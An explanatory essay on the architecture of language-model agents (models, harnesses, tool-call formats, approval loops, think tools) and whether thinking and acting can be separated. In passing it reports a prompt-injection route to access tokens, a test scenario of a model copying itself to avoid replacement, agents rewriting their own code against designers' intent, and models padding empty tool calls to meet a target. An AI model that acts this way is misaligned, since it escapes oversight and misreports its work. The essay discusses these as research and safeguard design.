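# Where thinking ends and acting begins in language-model agents

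## What a language-model agent is made of

A language-model agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using other software. A language model is a trained network that, given a text, produces the next piece of text. People use agents to write and repair software, do research, deal with customers and do office chores such as filing expenses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that only answers a single question doesn't meet that definition, even if it uses the same model as an agent.

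Engineers often describe an agent as an intelligence that thinks joined to a mechanism that acts. This description appears in product documentation, security papers and international reports, and a fair number of arguments about AI safety depend on it. Part of it is fact about how these systems run, but the rest is less clear.

### The parts

A language-model agent is built around a model that reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a special marker. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that each token is represented as an integer that picks out an entry in the model's vocabulary. The text the model receives is its context. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one run. Nothing outside the context influences that run, apart from what training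 has built into the model. The model has no standing access to a disk or a network, so an earlier exchange can affect a run only if something puts it back into the context.

The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model. It supplies the model's input, reads its output, runs tools and repeats the cycle. Many engineers call it a harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output, including the standing instructions at the start of each prompt.

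A tool is a function that the scaffold can run, such as a web search or a command that sends an email. The scaffold puts a description of each available tool into the context. The model can then produce a tool call, which is output in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments. The scaffold treats the call as a request to run the function, and the text that comes back is the tool result.

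A code interpreter is a tool that runs programs the model has written and returns their output. According to OpenAI's engineering post *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), the company's code interpreter runs only Python, while its newer shell tool accepts almost anything a person could type at a command line. Code run this way can delete files or leak passwords, so developers usually run it in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can reach.

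Many models also work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they produce an answer or a tool call. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts "thinking" in quotation marks when it describes this process, which is a reasonable precaution because the chain of thought consists of tokens, like the rest of the model's output.

### Finding a file and summarising it

Suppose someone asks an agent on a laptop to find the notes from the March budget meeting and summarise them. If the agent works like Codex, the scaffold on the laptop first assembles a prompt. The prompt includes standing instructions, the tool descriptions, a note on what the sandbox permits, the name of the agent's working folder and, at the end, the user's request. The scaffold then sends the prompt over the internet to the servers that run the model.

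The model may first write a few lines of chain of thought to the effect that the file's location is unknown and that listing the folder is a sensible start. It then writes a tool call for a command that lists files, and its output ends before anything has happened on the laptop.

The scaffold's parser, the code that recognises tool calls, picks out the request. The scaffold may be set to check the request against a list of permissions or to ask the user to approve it. The scaffold then runs the command, and the operating system returns a list of file names. The scaffold adds the call and the list to the end of the earlier text and sends it all back to the model.

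The model runs again, now on a longer text. One of the file names contains "budget" and "march", and the model produces a second call, for a command that prints that file's contents. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text. On the third run, the context includes the notes, and the model produces a summary with no tool call after it. The scaffold treats the missing call as the end of the turn and displays the summary.

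Longer tasks follow the same pattern. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to exhaust the context window, so Codex has to replace the accumulated text with something shorter and continue from there. A coding agent's closing message is often its least important product, because its main output is the code it has changed on the user's machine.

Even in this small case, the scaffold does more than pass text between the model and its tools. If the notes had been very long, a tool like the one Xu and colleagues describe would have returned only the beginning and end, marking where it had cut the middle. The model sets the length limit and the platform enforces it. A summary of that result would be based on incomplete notes unless another call retrieved the rest.

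The laptop listed the files, but the model matched "the notes from the March budget meeting" to one file name among dozens.

### The two-part picture

People who build agents tend to say that the model requests an action and the surrounding software carries it out. Xu and colleagues write that when engineers speak of a model "using a tool", the model in fact "only proposes a tool call" and cannot execute it on its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly says in *How tool use works* that the model emits a structured request and either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation. The model can describe sending an email but needs a tool to send one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), represents an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. The model reasons and proposes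 next steps, and the harness validates them, then dispatches or rejects them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the model the agent's "brain" and uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "brain" for Claude and its harness together, and "hands" for the sandboxes and tools. Its definition of the brain therefore includes the loop that reads and routes tool calls, which the safety report counts as scaffolding. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) doesn't divide the agent into brain and hands, and instead lists four components: the model (which it calls the "intelligence"), the harness, the tools and the environment.

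Much of this variation is harmless. Anthropic's engineers wanted components that could fail and be replaced independently, so they divided the system where that was convenient. Still, if there were a natural boundary between thinking and acting, one would expect engineers in the same company to divide systems there more often than they do.

The two-part picture also runs together three claims that stand on very different footings:

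- (a) The network's computation and the tool's execution are different processes, often on different machines.
- (b) All the thinking happens in the network and all the acting happens in the tools.
- (c) The gap between the two is a place where safety can be assured.

### Separate processes

In ordinary deployments, the network and the tools run separately. In the example, the model ran in a data centre and the file listing ran on a laptop. When a customer writes a tool for Claude, Anthropic receives only the tool's description and result, never its code. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, including web search, and can complete several rounds of tool use before returning anything to the customer's program, but the search is still a separate operation from the run of the network that requested it. Even when someone downloads a model and runs everything on one computer, there are usually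 two programs, one running the network and the other running the tools.

Anthropic's hosted agents show that thinking and acting are separate processes, since thinking can begin, and for some tasks finish, before actions have anywhere to run. An early version placed the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, a sealed-off software environment. Every session had to wait for that container to start, including sessions that would never use it. Anthropic then moved the harness out. According to its *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, Claude can now start reasoning before any container exists. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first token fell by roughly 60%.

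This is a modest claim, though. A word processor and a printer are separate in the same way, but that separation doesn't show which one was used to write a letter.

### Thinking here, acting there

The separation of processes does not imply that all the thinking is on one side and all the acting on the other. The most formal version of that stronger claim is in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026), which places a "latent reasoning space" between what an agent observes and what it does. In that space the system can plan, reflect and check candidate actions without altering the external environment. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) makes the idea a design rule, under which the part of an agent that reasons should be unable to carry anything out and the part that carries things out should be unable to reason. This is a requirement for builders to meet, and Fokou's complaint that the common defences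 for agents do not enforce such a separation suggests that not every agent already has it.

Some of what happens outside the network looks much like thinking. A code interpreter that works out an average does a calculation the model might otherwise have done in its chain of thought. Codex has a built-in tool that only updates a written plan of the task. Guo and colleagues, whose notation separates the model from the harness, attribute reasoning and decision to the model together with two parts of the harness, the context manager and the control loop. The harness controls which text reaches the model, and the model's conclusions depend heavily on that text.

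The network's side raises the opposite difficulty. The word "proposes" suggests that somebody considers the proposal. When a scaffold runs every well-formed call automatically, nobody does, and the model's output is the last point at which anything could have gone differently. The scaffold might have refused the call, and nothing would have happened with the network cable unplugged, but a manager also gets nothing done when the phone line is dead, and no one infers that managers only think. Text can also have effects without any tool, since a person who reads the summary of the budget meeting may cut a budget because of it.

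The division may still hold for some agents and some senses of "act", but the existence of two machines is not enough to establish it.

### The gap as a safeguard

Developers use the gap between model output and action to control what agents can do. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, defines the harness as the infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action. Liu considers it a practical place for institutions to specify which tools exist, which actions need approval and what each credential gives access to. Anthropic's redesign made access tokens more secure in this way. In the old single container, the code that Claude generated ran next to the tokens, so an attacker who hid malicious instructions in a document only had to get Claude to read its own environment. The redesign put the tokens where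 generated code cannot reach them.

That protection owes nothing to the idea that the model only thinks. A lock works the same whatever is behind the door.

The word "assured" is hard to justify because a check placed in the gap can stop only the calls that pass through it. Bolin mentions that the sandbox in Codex covers the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The check must also tell a bad call from a good one. Fokou gives the example of deleting a file, which is harmless if the file is temporary but may be disastrous if it is a configuration file. A simple rule about deletion will block too much or let too much through, and a checker that can weigh the context is already doing some reasoning of its own.

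### What people conclude from the picture

These distinctions would be a matter of taste if nobody built on them. People do, and in both directions.

Some researchers suggest that a system that only thinks would be safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would generate hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Its "actions", which the paper puts in quotation marks, would be strictly limited to computing those answers, and it would have no persistent goals. The paper also considers how such a system might still acquire the properties of an agent, through deliberate modification or unintended emergence. Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced AI, argues for having some systems make plans and others carry them out. He includes this separation of roles among the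 reasons to expect tractable solutions to safety problems.

A common way to test agents relies on the same reasoning. If the scaffold only carries out what the model has decided, then the model's answers to questions should show how the agent will behave. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this a strong and unsubstantiated assumption. In one of their examples, a prompt tells a model that it will be replaced tomorrow and has the access needed to copy itself, then asks whether it would. In a real deployment, the model would learn of the replacement from an email, alongside lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and to copy itself it would have to produce commands, not just answer yes. The two situations differ in their inputs, their possible outputs and the processing in between. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede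 that their evidence is preliminary and that the question remains open.

The evidence that a bare model is a poor guide to an agent is firmer for ability than for conduct. Liu cites an early demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, raised its score on a set of programming problems from 48.1% to 95.1%. A scaffold that doubles a score might not change how the model tends to behave. Even so, a decision to approve a model based on its test results does not cover the agents that other people will build from it.

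Even if the code that mediates between an agent's inputs and actions only executes, it holds the permissions, so it is risky to assume that it is correct. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) observes that security research on agents has made this assumption and concentrated on the model, third-party add-ons and the agent's behaviour as a whole. Fokou reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with more than 340,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, was found in early 2026 to have several critical vulnerabilities, with more than 21,000 installations exposed.

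## How text becomes an action

Before a scaffold can run a tool call, it has to find the call in the model's output. Commercial services usually do this on their own servers, so the customer's program receives a record with a function name and arguments but not the raw tokens. The raw format is easier to study in gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released for public download in August 2025. OpenAI (2025) published a guide to the models' format, Harmony, for people who run them on their own machines. OpenAI trained the models on this format, and they don't work properly without it.

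### One call, token by token

The guide's main example is a question about the weather in San Francisco. Before the model runs, the scaffold writes one long text made up of messages. Each message has a header, which gives the sender's role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool), followed by the content. Special tokens separate the parts. Each is a single entry in the model's vocabulary that doesn't stand for a word. Token 200006 opens a message, 200008 ends the header and starts the content, and 200007 closes the message.

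In the example, a system message sets the date and the amount of reasoning. A developer message describes three functions, including `get_current_weather`, with a short English comment on what each does. The user's question comes next. The text ends partway through a header, after the scaffold has written the token that opens a message and the word "assistant", and the model has to continue from there.

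In its first message, the model writes one sentence of chain of thought, stating that it needs the weather function. Special token 200007 ends the message, but the model keeps generating and starts a second one. The second header is longer and contains the role, a channel (a label for the message's purpose), and a recipient, `to=functions.get_current_weather`. Another special token, 200003, introduces the word "json", a common notation for structured data. The content of the message is `{"location":"San Francisco"}`. The model then produces token 200012, the call token.

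The network generates both its reasoning and the function's name that follows by next-token prediction, with no separate output for actions. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in a single vocabulary, and the server picks one.

A server runs the network once for each token, adding each new token to the text, until the network produces one on the server's list of stop tokens. Harmony has two stop tokens, 200012 (the call token) for a tool call and 200002 for a finished answer. If the server ignored the list, the network would continue producing tokens after 200012. So the server creates the pause in which tools run, although it depends on the model having learned to produce the call token.

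A parser then turns the tokens back into messages. OpenAI supplies one in a software library and instructs developers to leave out the stop token when they pass it the output. At this stage, a call differs from other text in having a recipient. A message on the same channel without a recipient is only for the user to read, such as an outline of the steps the model is about to take. The scaffold looks up the function named as the recipient and runs it with the arguments in the message. Engineers call this step dispatch, and the guide leaves it to the developer.

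The scaffold writes the result as a new message from `functions.get_current_weather` to the assistant, with the content `{"sunny": true, "temperature": 20}`. It adds this message to all the earlier text, including the chain-of-thought sentence, then opens another assistant message and starts the server again.

Nothing in that message shows how the result was produced. OpenAI's separate guide to function calling includes a horoscope function that returns the same forecast for every sign, that the user will befriend a baby otter next Tuesday. The model would receive the same tokens if an astrologer had typed the sentence by hand.

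Developers can also constrain a call while the model is generating it. By default, the model chooses between a tool call and ordinary text. OpenAI lets developers override that choice by requiring at least one call, naming the function the model must call, or ruling out calls. A strict mode keeps the arguments in the format the developer declared. People who run gpt-oss themselves can get a similar guarantee by enforcing a grammar during generation, which prevents the server from picking tokens that would break the format. The scaffold may therefore have partly determined the call before it reaches the parser.

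### ReAct and the invented observation

Earlier agents did not use special tokens. ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, elicited tool calls from models that had not been trained to make them. The prompt contained a few worked examples with alternating lines labelled Thought, Action and Observation, and the model continued the pattern for the new task. The Thought lines contained reasoning and had no effect outside the text. When the model wrote an Action line such as `Search[Collatz conjecture]`, the scaffold recognised the wording and ran the search.

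The observation was the awkward part because a model continuing a three-line pattern will write the third line as readily as the first two. Left alone, it would have made up a plausible search result and reasoned from it. The scaffold prevented this by treating the word "Observation" as a stop signal. It halted generation there, inserted the real search result, and let the model go on to the next thought.

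In ReAct, the scaffold stopped the model's output, whereas a Harmony model produces a token that signals the scaffold to step in. The two arrangements are otherwise similar, but the newer one is harder to misread. A line that begins with "Action" may be a request or part of a passage about how agents work. The call token has its own number in the vocabulary, so a scaffold can encode a quoted copy of it as ordinary characters, which a parser won't mistake for a call.

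### A loop in nine lines

The program that does all this can be very short. Stripped of details, it looks like this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    call = parse(output)
    if there is no call:
        return output
    result = run(call)
    context = context + result
```

Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, turn a loop of this kind into a working agent in about 60 lines of Python. Many research groups use their software-engineering agent, mini-SWE-agent, which has the same design. Its agent class, which contains the loop, is about 100 lines long, according to the developers' description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages (*Mini SWE Agent*). The whole agent, including the code for connecting to models, running commands and starting the program,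 is about 9,000 lines long, according to Willison (2026) in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

The agent's only tool is bash, a standard command-line shell. The agent has no search function or file editor, so the model edits files by writing shell commands. Each command runs in a fresh shell, so changing folders in one step has no effect on the next. The scaffold appends every model output and command result to the text and removes nothing.

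*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reproduces a complete run of version 1. The task was to test the Collatz conjecture and find the starting number up to a million with the longest sequence. The conjecture says that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you will eventually reach 1 from any starting number. The model listed the files in the folder, searched them for existing code, and then wrote and ran a script, which found the answer, 837,799, in 1.1 seconds. Its fourth and last command told the shell to print the phrase COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT. In the shell, this command only prints text, but mini-SWE-agent ends the run when a command's output begins with that phrase.

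Even such a thin scaffold can work well as an agent. The usual test has been SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public code repositories, in which automated tests check each fix. SWE-bench, the project behind the test, reported a score of 65% for mini-SWE-agent in July 2025. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a table of results up to September 2026, lists scores in mini-SWE-agent of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Vals AI, which tests models independently, no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. In the meantime, mini-SWE-agent switched from picking commands out of the model's text in version 1 to tool calling in version 2, and SWE-bench cautions that results from the two are not necessarily comparable. But the change of format can hardly account for more than 30 points, so most of the rise must come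 from better models.

Vals AI also tested two models in both the thin loop, mini-SWE-agent, and their makers' own coding products. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the problems in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. But the products were much quicker and cheaper. Claude Code took a little over two minutes and cost $0.67 per problem, compared with more than nine minutes and $1.92 for mini-SWE-agent. The products may simply stop sooner, and two comparisons on one benchmark aren't enough to show how much a scaffold helps.

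They do make it hard to credit the scaffold with knowing how to act. The early loop around GPT-3.5 that Liu cites roughly doubled a score, so having some loop matters a great deal. But when the loop does so little, the choice of commands has to come from the network. (The shell on the other side is anything but thin, and decades of other people's work went into the utilities that the model calls.)

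### What the loop decides

Using Gulati's notes, a reader can go through a run of version 1 and ask where each decision is made.

| What needs settling | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Which command to run | The model |
| Whether the output contains a command | The loop, which accepts exactly one marked block |
| How long a command may run | The loop, through a time limit |
| How the result appears in the context | The loop, through a template |
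| What to do about an error | The model, after the loop has passed on the error message |
| When the task is complete | The model, by having the shell print the agreed phrase |
| When to give up | The loop, at a limit on steps or cost |
| Whether the command is a good idea | The model, if anywhere |

The loop's decisions matter, since a badly chosen time limit can ruin a run, but none of them depends on what a command would do. The loop rejects two harmless file listings if they come in separate blocks, yet it runs a single command that would erase the working folder. The developers' protection against such a command is to let users run commands in a sandbox. Because every command is independent, a user can set this up by replacing one function call in the code.

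Scaffolds for commercial use add more components to the same loop. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, condenses long histories and uses a security analyser to examine each action before it runs. In the survey by Guo and colleagues, the harness may also retry a failed step, roll back a change or repair a faulty call. After a repair, the call that runs differs slightly from the one the model wrote.

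Scaffold code can also supply part of an action's content. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in any information the program already has. If the user has picked an order from a menu, the refund function should take no arguments, and the program should add the order number. The model then decides to issue a refund, and the program determines which order it applies to. OpenAI also recommends merging functions that always run one after the other, so that one call runs both.

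Permissions are the most important addition. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, documents several approval modes for its coding agent. Tools that only read, such as those that list or search files, always run without approval. Other tools, such as those that fetch web pages or hand work to another agent, normally need the user's approval. An automatic mode is designed to avoid most of these approval requests, and a mode called YOLO runs everything without review.

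### Three readers of one command

Suppose a user asks a model for help tidying a folder. The model outputs a sentence saying that an old report duplicates a newer one, then a code block with the command `rm report.txt`, which deletes the file without moving it to a bin. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent looks for code blocks labelled "bash". Models use the same layout when they show a command to a person, so the same output can go to three different readers.

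The first is a chat window, which displays the command in a box and leaves the file where it is. The user may paste the command into a terminal or decide to keep the old report.

The second is a loop that shows the user the command and waits for approval before running it. If the user refuses, the loop adds a note of the refusal to the context, and the model continues from there, possibly with a different suggestion.

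The third is a loop that runs everything, so the file is gone almost at once. Since `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds, the model receives an empty result and continues.

If the context is the same and the server makes the same random choices among likely tokens, the network performs the same computation in all three cases up to the end of the output. A recording of every operation inside the network would not show what happened to the file. In practice, developers give chat products and agents different instructions, so the outputs would often differ. But they don't have to, and a user can turn the second reader into the third by changing a setting.

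### Proposing, authorising and executing

"Acting" usually covers three things, and naming them separately makes the three cases easier to compare. Proposing means producing a specification of an operation that some reader will treat as a request. Authorising means deciding that a particular proposal will go ahead when it could have been refused. Executing means carrying out the operation.

The model proposes the deletion in both loops. In the chat window, its output is closer to advice, and the user authorises the command by pasting it into a terminal. In the loop that asks first, the user authorises the deletion, and the scaffold and operating system execute it. In the loop that runs everything, nobody authorises this particular deletion, although somebody chose the setting. LangChain's YOLO mode has the user acknowledge the risk once and stores that acknowledgement, so the user consents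 to commands in bulk before anyone has seen them.

A model can also authorise actions. LangChain describes an automatic mode in which the scaffold first checks each call covered by the approval policy against a narrow set of fixed rules. If the rules don't allow the call, the session's current model reviews the call's effects against what the user asked for. After repeated denials, or if the review itself fails, the scaffold goes back to asking the user for approval. LangChain warns that this mode is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee that the model's actions are safe.

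GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models did, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers developers a prompt that makes it carry on. Under this prompt, the model needs no permission for reversible or read-only work, and should prepare a change completely before asking a person to approve it. The model therefore has a part in authorisation, because it has to judge which of its proposals a person will see. If it wrongly takes a deletion to be reversible, only a check in the scaffold could stop the call.

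### "The model cannot execute, so it does not act"

InfoQ (2026), in a report on the post by Xu and colleagues, repeated the point that a model only proposes its tool calls. A reader could easily conclude from this that the model does not act.

The premise is true. In the weather example, the network produced only a series of integers, and it would have produced the same ones if the developer had described the weather function but never written the code for it.

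The conclusion needs a second premise, that whatever cannot execute an operation does not perform it. But this premise would imply that nobody has ever deleted a computer file. A person who types `rm report.txt` at a terminal doesn't execute anything either. The shell reads the line and starts a program, the program calls the operating system to remove the file, and the operating system blocks the removal if the person lacks permission.

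Each link in this chain passes a request to the next, but links differ in whether they can refuse a request and on what grounds. In a loop that runs every command the model outputs, the operating system could in principle still refuse, but it won't for an ordinary file in the user's own folder. The model's output then determines what happens to the file. Proposing `rm report.txt` is enough to delete it, while a command to list the folder leaves it in place.

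A model's text can cause an action only because a developer built a loop that executes it, so the developer shares responsibility for the result. But the model still takes part in the action, just as a person who types a command into a terminal does, even though someone else wrote the shell.

The objection that causing an effect is not enough for acting is stronger. Suppose the user asks how to delete a file from the command line, and the model gives `rm report.txt` as an illustration. A loop like version 1 of mini-SWE-agent would find one command in one block and run it. The output would cause a deletion here too, but this looks like an accident of parsing, as if someone had read a sentence aloud near a voice-controlled lock. So models don't necessarily act whenever their output has effects. The argument from execution still fails, because it would imply that the model doesn't act even when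 it deletes a file deliberately, and for a reason unrelated to the difference between the two cases.

The gap between proposal and execution still matters as a safeguard, and a check there takes very little code. In the nine-line loop, the line that runs the call would become four:

```
if approved(call):
    result = run(call)
else:
    result = "The user refused this command."
```

A check can be added without retraining the model, and it receives the exact command before the command runs. No similar check is possible for people, because nobody can read an instruction on its way from the brain to the hand.

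A harness that can reject a call may never do so. OpenAI's guide to function calling refers to "actions suggested by the model", but it also tells developers that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result". The instruction is practical, since the call needs a reply. A developer can return a refusal instead, because the result may be any text, but this takes extra code, and without that code the file is unprotected.

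### Calls that do not wait

In both ReAct and Harmony, the model and its tools take turns. This alternation would be a natural place to draw the boundary between thinking and acting.

OpenAI's *Async tool calling* explains that an ordinary tool call pauses the model's turn, but that with GPT-6 Astra and later models, a developer can mark a tool as asynchronous so that the model continues without the result. In OpenAI's example, the model is asked to look up the weather in Paris and, meanwhile, list three essentials for any city trip. It issues the weather call and goes straight on to the list. The developer's program still runs the lookup, but in the background, and later sends back the result with an identifier that matches it to the original call.

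Without the pause, no scaffold stops the model where the observation is due, so it could write its own prediction there, which was also a difficulty with ReAct. OpenAI's example includes instructions to use the actual result when it arrives and never to invent one. ReAct enforced this rule in code, but OpenAI's example relies on the model to follow it.

Some tasks need the result before they can continue. For these, OpenAI suggests that developers define a tool for waiting. In one example, the model starts two price lookups, works on something else, and calls the waiting tool when it is ready to compare the prices. The program returns both prices, then reports that the wait is over. Here the model triggers the pause with another call, whereas in Harmony the server imposes a pause after every call.

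The slow party can also be a person. OpenAI describes a tool that asks the user a question, such as whether a report is for executives or engineers, while the model keeps gathering facts. The user's answer comes back as the tool result, so the person does the tool's job rather than deciding whether a proposed action should run, as in the loop that asks first.

OpenAI notes that the developer's program can start each job as soon as the call is complete, while the rest of the model's output is still arriving. If the deletion of `report.txt` were an asynchronous call, the program could delete the file before the model wrote that the old report was the only copy. A check between the call and its execution would still work, but it would have to be based on what the model had written by then.

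## Thinking as a label on output

An agent's output usually reaches the scaffold already labeled as reasoning, tool calls or replies, so a natural way to separate thinking from acting is to treat the reasoning as thought and the tool calls as action. These labels are more promising than the pause after a tool call, which can't be the boundary because a model can keep writing while its tools run.

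However, the model writes those labels itself, in the same stream of tokens as the reasoning and the tool calls. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a single training procedure also taught the gpt-oss models both to reason in a chain of thought and to use tools. The procedure was a form of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

### Thoughts as actions

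ReAct, the method that elicited lines labelled Thought, Action and Observation, came with a definition of a thought. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, start from the usual description of an agent in an environment. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set A. Its choice depends on the context so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action in that context. Yao and colleagues then enlarge the set of actions:

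Â = A ∪ L

Here L is the space of language, and an action âₜ taken from L is a thought. A thought does not affect the environment, so no observation follows it. It only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and the agent's next choice depends on this longer context.

Under this definition, thinking is a kind of action for which the environment returns no observation. This fits badly with the picture of thinking and acting as two separate parts of an agent, since in ReAct a single policy chooses between them.

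A scaffold has to identify actions by their wording, even though the definition sorts them by their effects. One worked example in ReAct's prompt concerns how Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, got his name. The Thought line mentions a need to search for Milhouse, and the Action line, `Search[Milhouse]`, has nearly the same content. Strictly speaking, the Action line also belongs to L, because it is language. It counts as a member of A only because the scaffold treats Action lines as requests.

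In two of the test environments, thoughts had no label of their own. The prompt for WebShop, a simulated online shop, puts `think[...]` on an Action line, just like `search[...]` and `click[...]`, and the observation that follows is "OK." The prompt for ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, has a similar `think:` command with the same reply. Contrary to the definition, these thoughts produce an observation, but it carries no information because it is always the same.

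Thoughts had no effect on these environments, but agents did better with thoughts than without. In WebShop, the success rate was 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without. In ALFWorld, using the best of six prompts for each method, it was 71% with thoughts and 45% without. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance in tasks like ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions or the content of the thoughts. The cause of the early gains is therefore in doubt, but the definition doesn't depend on that cause.

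A thought cannot bring in new information because it returns no observation. Yao and colleagues examined samples of correct and incorrect runs on questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. When the model could only think, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures. When it could also search, they accounted for none. However, the model scored slightly lower overall with searches (27.4%) than without (29.4%), partly because it made more reasoning errors, such as repeating the same step.

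### Internal and external actions

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a finer division in a framework called CoALA. It separates external actions, also called grounding, which involve something outside the agent, such as a robot, a website or a person in conversation, from internal actions, which involve the agent's own memory. CoALA gives an agent a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory for facts, experiences and skills. It classifies internal actions by which memory they use and whether they read or write.

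| Action | What it does | Where | Stage of the agent's cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Uses the model to update working memory | Internal | Planning |
| Retrieval | Reads from long-term memory | Internal | Planning |
| Learning | Writes to long-term memory | Internal | Execution |
| Grounding | Interacts with the outside world | External | Execution |

Writing to long-term memory therefore counts as learning, which is internal. But an agent in CoALA doesn't treat learning like the other internal actions, reasoning and retrieval. It uses those two to plan, then selects and executes either a learning action or a grounding action. The framework thus has two boundaries, one between internal and external actions and another between planning and execution. Saving a note is internal, like thinking, but it is part of execution, like sending an email.

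Internal actions can also be harmful. In CoALA, long-term memory includes the network's weights and the agent's own code, so an agent that rewrites its own program performs an internal action. Sumers and colleagues consider this much riskier than storing a fact, because it can introduce bugs or allow the agent to subvert its designers' intentions. CoALA counts conversation as a form of grounding, so a polite reply to a customer is an external action. A safeguard that covered only external actions would check the reply but not the rewritten program.

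It can also be unclear what is inside an agent. Suppose the agent that summarised the budget notes saves a reminder of which folder they were in to a text file on the user's laptop. The command that writes the reminder may look just like one that edits a report. Sumers and colleagues suggest asking who controls the stored information. Wikipedia is external because other people can change it without warning, whereas an offline copy that only the agent may write to can count as internal memory. By that test, the reminder is external if the user also edits the file. Sumers and colleagues add that practitioners may choose the framing they prefer, provided it is consistent and useful.

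### A tool for thinking

In March 2025, Anthropic described a way to build thinking as a tool. Willison's *The "think" tool* reproduces the definition that developers give the model. The tool is named "think" and takes one argument, a text called `thought`. Its description tells the model that using the tool brings in no new information and leaves the database as it was, and that the only effect is to add the thought to a log.

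It has no code for the scaffold to run, so the thought stays in the context. This is nearly identical to ReAct's `think[...]`, written in the notation of newer models.

In 2025, Anthropic tested the think tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy while using tools to look up and change records. The score depends on whether the database at the end of the conversation matches the correct final state. The think tool cannot read or change the database, so it can raise the score only by changing what Claude does afterwards.

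On the airline tasks, Claude's success rate on a single attempt was 0.570 with the think tool and an optimised prompt, compared with 0.370 with neither. On the retail tasks, where the policy is easier to follow, it was 0.812 with the tool alone and 0.783 without it. The improvement held when Anthropic measured how often Claude succeeded in every one of up to five attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench, a similar tool raised the average score by 1.6%.

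The airline result measures the combined effect of the tool and the optimised prompt. The prompt included examples of how to reason about customers' requests, and the tool produced a smaller gain without it. None of Anthropic's four airline set-ups used the prompt without the tool, so the prompt could account for much of the difference.

Anthropic contrasted the think tool with extended thinking, a feature that has Claude reason before it starts its response. An agent often needs to think later, for example when a tool result conflicts with company policy. Willison's explanation is that the model had already learned when to use a tool, and the think tool let it apply that training to stopping and writing down more thoughts.

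Anthropic has since added a note to its post recommending extended thinking over the think tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved. A developer who follows this advice moves the model's deliberation from tool calls into reasoning text. The agent would then make fewer tool calls, although it might be doing just as much to the database.

The count can also mislead in the other direction. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, gave coding agents a numerical target, such as making at least 50 tool calls, so that they would gather evidence instead of reasoning at length from assumptions. Claude models responded well, but Gemini and Grok models frequently produced empty tool calls until they reached the number. These calls were formatted as actions but accomplished nothing, and they weren't thoughts either.

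Tools named "think" can do different things. Docker documents one that stores the model's thoughts and returns all of them on every call. The stored thoughts can outgrow the model's context window, and deleting a session does not securely erase them. In CoALA's terms, each call both writes to a memory and reads from it. If a model sent the same sentence to Anthropic's tool and to Docker's, only Docker's would keep a stored record of it.

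### Tools inside the reasoning channel

Harmony, the format of the gpt-oss models, has the reverse arrangement, with tools inside the thinking. OpenAI's guide defines three channels: final for answers to the user, analysis for the chain of thought, and commentary mainly for calls to developer-supplied functions.

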